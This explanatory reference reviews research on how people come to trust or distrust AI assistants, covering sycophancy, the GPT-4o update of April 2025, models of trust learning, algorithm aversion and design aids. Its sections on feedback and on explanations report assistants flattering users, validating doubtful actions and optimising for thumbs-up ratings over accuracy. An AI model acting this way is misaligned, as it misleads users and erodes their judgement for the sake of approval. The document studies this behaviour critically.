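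The overlap is a problem for questionnaires because researchers often treat such ratings as separate findings. If a new explanation raises trust, perceived trustworthiness and perceived accuracy, it may have changed one impression that people reported three times. The overlap also suggests that some studies would do better to ask only how likely the answer is to be right. A trust rating of 70 has no correct value, but researchers can score replies to that question against the truth, as Steyvers and colleagues did with readers of chatbot answers.

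People usually rate a single answer just after reading it, before they know whether it was correct, and Ventura's participants never found out. Nearly all of them were also unfamiliar with apps of this kind, and the sample was not designed to include dermatologists, who could have judged the images themselves. Companies collect similar ratings when they show users two answers side by side and ask which is better. These comparisons have the same weakness when users asked because they didn't know the answer.

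### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people using a product for their own purposes, which is an advantage over ratings from paid participants. But the sample includes only people who choose to rate, and someone who was mildly satisfied, or who closed the window in annoyance, may not. People also rate during or soon after the conversation, often before they have acted on the advice.

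Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) show in *Who's in Charge?* why it matters when users give feedback. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs or replace her judgement, for example by confirming that others were persecuting her or by scripting her messages to a partner. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Yet among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

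These ratings don't prove that users preferred the worse answer, since they weren't offered a better one to the same question. People who bring personal problems to an assistant may also rate more generously than people with a bug to fix. Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

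### How feedback can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant may accept a user's wrong answer to a sum, for example. It may also approve unduly of the user's actions or self-image, which Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that she did what was right for her, the reply is flattering even though it contradicts what she wrote.

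Feedback can make an assistant more likely to agree with people without anyone intending it. Companies commonly train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions as the reward when they train the assistant. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more directly as a reward. If people tend to rate agreement highly, training makes agreement more common, and the new model then gets better ratings than the old one.

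Suppose users state an opinion in each of 100 questions and are right in 60 of them. An assistant that always answers correctly agrees with them 60 times and corrects them 40 times. If users rate every answer, and give a thumbs-up to 90% of agreeing answers but only 50% of corrections, this assistant gets 54 + 20 = 74 thumbs-up. An assistant that always agrees gets 90, which is 16 more, even though only 60% of its answers are correct.

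Rewarding a coding assistant for accepted suggestions creates the same difficulty, but a programmer may see a test fail, while someone wrongly told that she was right in an argument may never find out. Agreement can also discourage checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion.

Training a preference model to favour honest answers doesn't necessarily stop it from preferring responses that could distort the user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to cause such distortion.

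### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about a day.

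OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

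The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users can favour agreeable answers, and that memory of the user can also worsen sycophancy in some cases. Neither account compares the update with the same update trained without thumbs data, so how much that data contributed remains unknown.

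OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the responses of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training on thumbs ratings had made the model more agreeable, that fault would tend to show up as an improvement in a trial that counted the same kind of ratings.

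Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone, and were not asked to check for sycophancy. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

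### Do people prefer assistants that agree with them?

The best experimental evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On questions asking for general advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

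The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it was not wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up, and regretted the lack of bins.

These comparisons depend on whose responses serve as the human standard. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned the use of highly rated online comments and expert responses as that standard, as quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). The team's reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, acknowledges that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser and an editor. The human figure for the Reddit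 posts was 0% by design, because the team had selected posts with that verdict. This criticism doesn't affect the experiments on users, which compared one kind of AI answer with another.

The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dilemma, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. The first also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model and discussed a real conflict from their own lives with it over eight turns.

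| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments in the table, they also reported 6% to 8% more trust in the model's ability, 6% to 9% more trust in its integrity, and 13% more willingness to return to it with similar questions. The 2025 preprint, which covered only those two experiments, also reported higher trust. Its analysis of the live chats adjusted for people's attitudes to AI, personality and background. Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in that analysis, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in the published version.

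Differences this small would hardly matter in one conversation, but they could matter a great deal in training, which applies the same preference over and over. In the imagined dilemmas, the better-rated answer contradicted the human consensus. Trust rose when it should have fallen, and many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, identifies five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy and criticises the field for not evaluating how people perceive it.

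In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but a sycophantic reply changed their view of the conflict about as much as when they thought a person had written it. Asking these participants how much they trusted AI would therefore have been a poor way to judge how much it could influence them.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from liking praise and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. The disapproving answers were also not necessarily better, since some participants in the live chats may have been in the right and nobody could check.

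### What feedback is good for

Feedback is still necessary. A test with known answers can show that an explanation is correct, but not that a beginner could follow it or that it answered the question she meant to ask. It also can't grade a condolence letter. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals changes in tone that its own tests miss. Programmers in the Copilot survey said which tool made them feel productive, and a count of passing tests wouldn't show that.

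The GPT-4o episode also supports this, since the warning that turned out to be right came from the impressions of expert testers. They had spent a long time with the models and knew how OpenAI wanted them to behave, so they could notice a change that pleased other users. Their opinions were useful partly because they could explain what bothered them, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating doesn't allow.

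High ratings for questionable conversations can also reflect a real benefit. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to a landlord may understand what she is delegating and be glad not to write it herself. Whether she was right to be pleased depends on what happens after she sends it.

Companies could learn more about whether an assistant's advice helped by asking users later. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who returns after a month knows whether the advice worked, or at least whether she regrets taking it. But the sample will exclude people who gave up on the assistant during that month, and they are likely to include many of those it served worst.

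## How people's reliance changes with experience

Each time a person learns whether an assistant's suggestion was right, she can revise how much she trusts the next one. Psychologists often describe this learning with a simple rule, in which she adjusts her expectation by a fraction of the difference between what she expected and what happened. If she was 90% sure of a suggestion and it was wrong, the difference is large and her trust should fall a good deal, whereas it should hardly change if the suggestion was right.

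In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether they were right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

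The AI was a simulation that was right half the time. Each participant met one of four versions of it, chosen at random:

| AI's confidence | Best rule for the participant | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

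Participants improved in all four conditions. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. With the reversed AI, d′ rose from about −0.4 to 1.0, so people went from being misled by its confidence to making some use of it.

The task was much easier than judging a real assistant. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, so someone who knew the best rule would have been right 97% of the time. The AUROC for this separation was above 0.99 in the standard condition, compared with 0.71 for the language model that rated its own chances of resolving geometry conjectures.

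### One update, step by step

Li and Steyvers then fitted a model of how each person's trust changed from trial to trial. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The model converts the AI's stated confidence, $c_t$, into the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, $v_t$:

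$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Baseline trust, $b_t$, raises or lowers a person's estimate of the AI's chance of being right at every level of stated confidence. Sensitivity, $w_t$, determines how much the stated confidence affects that estimate. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ gives the AI the same chance of being right as its stated confidence. If $w$ is 0 she ignores the stated confidence, and if $w$ is negative she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. Participants started with a $b$ of about 0.60 and a $w$ of about 0.69 on average, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, they gave it about a 65% chance of being right.

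After each trial the person learns the outcome, $g_t$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is the outcome minus her estimate, and it changes both quantities:

$$\delta_t = g_t - v_t$$

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ lie between 0 and 1. Each person has separate rates for trials in which the AI was right and trials in which it was wrong.

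Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI starts with $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.6$ and has the average learning rates for that condition. The AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong.

1. Her estimate in log odds is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.92, which is a probability of 0.87.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87.
3. The learning rate for baseline trust after an error is 0.46, so $b$ falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.20.
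4. The learning rate for sensitivity after an error is 0.05, so $w$ falls to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.2 = 0.50.

The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, she gives it a 79% chance of being right instead of 87%. If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been only 0.13 and her estimate would have risen to 91%. One confident error therefore lowers her trust about twice as much as one confident success raises it, mainly because the error is more surprising.

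By the last trial, people with the overconfident AI had an average $b$ of −1.9 and a $w$ of about 2.8. With those values, they would think the AI more likely right than wrong once its confidence passed a threshold of about 66%, not far from the ideal 75%. For people with the underconfident AI, the threshold was about 29%, close to the ideal 25%.

The model's predictions matched people's judgements in 75% of trials. Li and Steyvers report no comparison with rival models, so the fit doesn't show that people learn by this particular rule.

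### When high confidence signals an error

In the reversed condition, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed. The reversed AI's confidence was just as informative, but to use it, participants had to give up the natural assumption that a confident answer is more likely to be right.

In the model, a person does this by moving $w$ from a positive value through zero to a negative one. Learners moved it much faster than non-learners, with an average learning rate for sensitivity after an AI error of 0.50, compared with 0.015. If a learner and a non-learner with these average rates both start with $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.6$, one AI error at 80% confidence lowers the learner's $w$ to 0.04 and the non-learner's only to 0.58.

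Non-learners' average sensitivity was 0.01 by the end, compared with −2.15 for learners. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but they hadn't learned that it made the AI more likely to be wrong. Someone at that point may reasonably conclude that the confidence number is meaningless and ignore it, leaving her to guess whether to trust an AI that is right half the time.

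The learning rates describe this failure more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same judgements they used to identify non-learners. Participants who lost interest would also seem to have low learning rates, and the maximum bonus of 50 cents may have given them little reason to stay interested. But boredom should have affected every condition, so it probably doesn't account for most of the 44%.

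Few assistants are less reliable overall when they are more confident, but this could happen within one kind of task, such as legal work, if an assistant hedges about sound arguments and cites invented cases without hesitation. Carla accepted every wrong suggestion because the wrong ones read more smoothly. She would have to learn a similar pattern, in which smoother suggestions are more likely to be wrong.

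### Learning without the answers

Li and Steyvers told participants the outcome within seconds, 50 times in a row. A programmer whose tests fail gets feedback nearly as fast, but someone who takes an assistant's advice on tax may not learn whether it was right for a year. An applicant who doesn't get a job after an assistant rewrote her application can't tell whether the rewriting was to blame. Someone who asks about a historical event out of curiosity may never find out whether the answer was true.

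Jones and colleagues tested what happens without feedback. The students described at the start of this reference learned the correct answer after each conversation. Other students had an advisor that had been wrong about all four earlier questions, and some received no feedback. The table gives the share who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question, on which it always disagreed with them.

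| Fifth question | Feedback | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference. The last two rows are better evidence because they come from an experiment that assigned feedback at random, while the first two come from separate experiments run at different times. When students received feedback, their trust mostly fell after errors rather than growing after successes, because they had followed the advisor readily from the start.

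Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed an advisor that had been wrong every time. Each question had only two possible answers, so doing the opposite of what an always-wrong advisor recommends gives the right answer every time. Many people didn't do this, as with the reversed AI.

Students without feedback were somewhat aware of the problem. They rated the advisor that had been wrong as incorrect more often than the one that had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this didn't reduce their reliance on the fifth question. They could also sometimes recognise a bad argument when they felt sure of their own answer. On the first question, before the advisor had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. A person's own knowledge can therefore replace some of the missing feedback,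 although people often consult an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

Feedback can also depend on whether the person takes the advice. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research in which people who rejected a machine's recommendation missed the chance to see whether it was right. A doctor who overrules an AI's recommendation for a biopsy, for example, gets no laboratory result that could prove her wrong. Under-reliance can therefore continue indefinitely, whereas over-reliance tends to produce bad outcomes that can correct it.

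Researchers have rarely studied how people's reliance on AI changes with experience. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave participants feedback on outcomes, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. None compared people who got feedback with people who didn't.

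What people learn can also become wrong when a provider replaces the model. Suppose a participant has fully adapted to the overconfident AI and then, without notice, gets the standard one. When it reports 60% confidence, she expects about a 32% chance that the answer is right, so she rejects it. But more than 90% of the standard AI's answers at that confidence level are right. She would need to see a new series of outcomes to learn this, and she may not see them if she keeps rejecting the answers.

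### Reactions to visible mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandon a good algorithm too quickly after seeing it make mistakes. In its five studies, people chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. In one, 361 people predicted how well business students had done. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither.

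People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though human forecasts had larger errors in every study. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen neither set of forecasts. Seeing their own errors barely reduced people's confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

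Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was much closer but still too high. After lowering their opinion of the model, they mistakenly chose a worse forecaster.

The effect was also smaller than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests, at least in the largest study, which had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 55% of people who had seen its forecasts still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The team ran this study to replicate the airline experiment because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the three studies about business students, participants also had to choose one forecaster for all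 ten paid forecasts, whereas users of an assistant can reject one bad suggestion and accept the next.

Later work has examined why people react this way. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn can reduce this aversion. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments with 905 people, the preference for humans over AI became much weaker when both improved over time.

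The kind of mistake also matters. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman describe four experiments on "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. People relied less on algorithms after seeing such mistakes, and giving participants more expertise reduced this effect in the first experiment. The effect could distort trust in a chatbot that solves hard problems but sometimes miscounts the letters in a word. A user may judge the chatbot by the errors she can spot, which are weak evidence of its accuracy on questions she can't check.

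### From minutes to months

These experiments cover minutes of experience. The median participant in Li and Steyvers's study finished in about nine minutes. Jones and colleagues' students had five conversations of at most five minutes each, and Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory studies took about 20 minutes. *Authorship Drift* (2026) also covers a single task, in which people wrote with a language model's help. Their trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount. Trust rose mainly among people who started with little of it.

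Studies of repeated sessions also tend to find growing trust. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its flaws. Neither finding shows that people got better at telling good answers from bad ones. Ratings of competence can rise because users have learned what to ask for, or because the assistant has become familiar.

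Errors may also matter less to people who already find an assistant useful. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner relied on a chatbot to build an investor presentation, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in more important ways. A medical student said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after receiving a false figure in investment advice.

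This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, but the samples differ. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, so their sample excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot while checking it more carefully, and interviews can't establish how often these users accepted wrong answers.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is a small study, but the longest to combine repeated surveys with problems that have correct answers. It surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. Each time, participants solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and could consult ChatGPT. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their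 accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were also more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it.

The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left and others joined, so the figures don't describe the same group over time. Daily use could have risen because light users dropped out. The growth of auto-approval among experienced users of coding agents could have a similar explanation. The researchers recruited whoever was available, had no comparison group and ran no tests of statistical significance.

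Reported accuracy on the four problems fell from 95.2% to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%, but different people may have answered the easier and harder problems. The first three percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21, and the last to 11 out of 23. The study gives reason to suspect that people find AI-assisted answers easier to believe than to check, but it can't show that six months of use made this worse.

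### Tracking trust during use

If people adjust their trust poorly by themselves, software might track it for them and warn them when it goes wrong. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of the user's trust, $H_t$, and one of the system's trustworthiness, $M_t$. The difference between them is the trust gap:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

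A user counts as over-trusting when her estimated trust exceeds the estimated trustworthiness by more than a small threshold, and as under-trusting when it falls short by more than the same amount. Whether she accepts each response makes up about 85% of the trust estimate, and her ratings make up the rest. The trustworthiness estimate changes when a hidden observer records that a response was flawed or improved.

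Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over a total of 144 steps. In 16 of the 25 cases where the observer introduced a flaw, the estimate of the user's trust didn't change. People may have missed the flaws, but a measure based mainly on acceptance would also fail to detect new doubts in users who accepted the response anyway.

The software's own settings caused some of the apparent miscalibration. Ding and colleagues set the system's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the model's score on a general exam benchmark, while users' trust averaged 0.658 before they had seen any responses. Every session therefore began in under-trust. The thresholds were also so strict that the software would have called for intervention in 103 of the 144 steps. The researchers intended the legal tasks to trigger the most interventions because those tasks carried the highest risk,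 but they triggered the fewest.

They present these problems as lessons for the next version. The gap is meaningful only if 0.7 means the same thing on the user's scale as on the system's, and the design doesn't ensure that. Li and Steyvers avoided this problem by comparing people's judgements with outcomes, which requires knowing the right answers.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) also measures calibration by outcomes. Its trust calibration distance is the reward the best possible decisions would have earned minus the reward the person and the AI actually earned together. For Dana, who ended with 78 right answers out of 100, the distance is 22. She and the AI both got ten of those 22 questions wrong, so she could not have gained those points by trusting the AI more or less.

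To reduce the distance, Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the circumstances and learns from the rewards. It estimates the best answer to each case from the case's details and the opinions of the person and the AI. An indicator then marks each opinion as one to trust if it agrees with that estimate, or to distrust if it doesn't.

They tested this on recorded decisions from three earlier experiments and report rewards 10% to 38% higher. In one experiment, 21 doctors made 8,619 diagnoses from colonoscopy videos with an AI's help. When the scores are converted to accuracy, the doctors were right 80% of the time alone and 85% after seeing the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The best of three bandit algorithms reached 96%.

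No doctor saw the indicator, so the test measures how well the algorithm predicts right answers, not whether people would follow its warnings. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and one of the three did worse than the doctors in the colonoscopy test, so a hospital would need past cases to choose among them. The algorithm also learned the outcome immediately after each decision. A clinic would usually have to wait for a laboratory to examine the tissue, and if the doctor removed none, there would be no result.

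## What helps people rely on an assistant correctly

Designers usually can't tell which of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, or they would remove them. But they can change what people see with each suggestion, such as the assistant's confidence or an explanation, and what people must do before accepting it, such as giving their own answer first. Almost any such change can make people accept more suggestions or fewer. It improves their judgement only if it affects their acceptance of right and wrong suggestions differently.

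Raees and Papangelis sorted what their 22 experiments had varied by its effect on appropriate reliance:

| Effect | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept), explanations in the form of a deduction, second opinions, cognitive effort |
| None | Explanations by example, explanations that list influential features, showing the AI's uncertainty |
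| Negative | Task difficulty, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |

Each entry is based on one to three experiments, which is too few to rank the methods. Some entries, such as making the task harder, aren't things anyone would do to help people. The result on showing uncertainty comes from a single experiment by Ma and colleagues, which mainly studied people's confidence in themselves. Domain knowledge is a surprising entry in the negative row, because the review reports elsewhere that people without expertise rely on AI too heavily.

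### Confidence in numbers and in words

Showing a confidence score can help if the score is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones and people know how to read it. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to read such scores, but they had immediate feedback and an unusually clear signal.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested several ways of improving reliance. Doctors saw diagnoses from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. The scores were calibrated by design but only modestly useful for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, since they ranged evenly from 50% to 95%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.69. Even with these scores, doctors who initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis went on to accept it 26% of the time if their trust in the AI was high, and 8% of the time if it was lower.

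Confidence scores from different assistants may not be comparable either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which human teams answered questions with help from AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Across the tournaments, when humans and AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AIs' confidence did little better than chance.

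Assistants can also express doubt in words. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, readers judged the answers' accuracy better and were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's internal confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Developers in the JetBrains study liked coloured warnings, but nobody tested whether the colours changed which suggestions they accepted.

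### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

A language model can generate an argument for almost any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason used GPT-4o to generate a three- or four-sentence explanation for every option in their questions, including the wrong ones. If readers can't tell a good argument from a fluent one, explanations make both right and wrong answers look better to them.

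In signal detection terms, the explanation can make a person accept more without making her more sensitive to the difference. Suppose it improves her impression of every answer by half a standard deviation:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |
| With explanations | 69% | 50% | 0.5 |

Whether explanations help depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the person is right in the other 30, the person ends up with about 56 right answers without explanations and 63 with them. If the AI is right in only 30, explanations lower the person's score from 63 to 56.

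An explanation can help people more if checking it is easier than solving the problem. A reader who can't interpret a contract on her own may still be able to check that the clause an assistant quotes exists and means what the assistant claims, but a general account of contract law wouldn't help her check the answer. Length alone doesn't help, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

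Gor and colleagues examined which features of explanations predicted people's choices and which predicted right answers. Quotation marks predicted which of two explanations a team would choose 70% of the time, but only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. The best predictor of a right answer, at 76%, was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. In one round, a team dropped its own answer, which one AI had given with 95% confidence. It chose a less confident AI's answer instead because "I trust [System 1's] citation more". The citation came from the question, and the answer was right.

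These are correlations, and AIs may write better explanations for easier questions. Training a model to win acceptance could also teach it to quote more without reasoning better, because quotation marks are easy to add.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think about an answer before they accept it. An assistant might withhold its answer until the user gives her own, make her wait, or show its advice only when she asks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), one of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis list as positive. The designs led to less over-reliance than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that chose designs by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the effective ones.

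Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Berger and colleagues' participants already rejected good advice too often, so a design that lowered acceptance further would probably have harmed them. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis also showed that answering first does not necessarily help people choose when to follow the AI.

People also weigh the benefit of a right answer against the work of finding it, according to Raees and Papangelis. Someone will reread an email to her boss more carefully than she will check an AI's label for the mood of a tweet. A compulsory pause gives her time to think without making her more motivated to do so.

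### Second opinions

If two assistants often make different mistakes, users can decide which answers to check by seeing where the two disagree. Suppose each is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right about 94% of the time. If both products run on the same model and always agree, they will still be right only 80% of the time, so comparing them doesn't help. If a single assistant contradicts itself when asked again, its answer may also need checking.

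Gor and colleagues' study is a good test because its participants were skilled and wanted to win. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams, which chose from 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one phase of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

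Teams failed to adopt available correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong at first, and gave up a right answer in 1.7% of the cases where they were right. These rates look far better than those in most experiments, but they include many easy decisions:

| Situation | Cases | Rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Team wrong at first, correct advice available** | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure of its answer | 820 | 1.1% |
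| Team confident in its answer | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| **Team right at first** | 666 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% |

Teams lose little by taking an AI's answer when they have no firm answer of their own, and they have little reason to switch when they are right and the AI agrees. They did much worse on the harder tests, the confident mistakes and the 62 cases without support. The percentages are approximate because the two main groups can't overlap, yet together they contain 1,664 cases, more than the total number of decisions.

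In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 79%, and the range would be wider if a few teams account for most of the cases. These 20 cases make up about half of all the times teams failed to adopt correct advice.

Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But trusting an answer that has support is often sensible. By their counts, a team and one AI agreed on the right answer while the other AI was wrong in at least 183 cases. So when a team and one AI disagreed with the other AI and one side was right, the pair was right at least 85% of the time. The teams may have been following a good rule in the cases where it failed. To do better,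 they would have needed a way to recognise those cases, such as checking the dissenting AI's evidence.

### Adapting to the user's trust

The same warning can't suit both a person who trusts an assistant too much and one who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried giving people reasons to accept advice when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high.

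Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople with degrees answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and that rating determined what the AI showed them next. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

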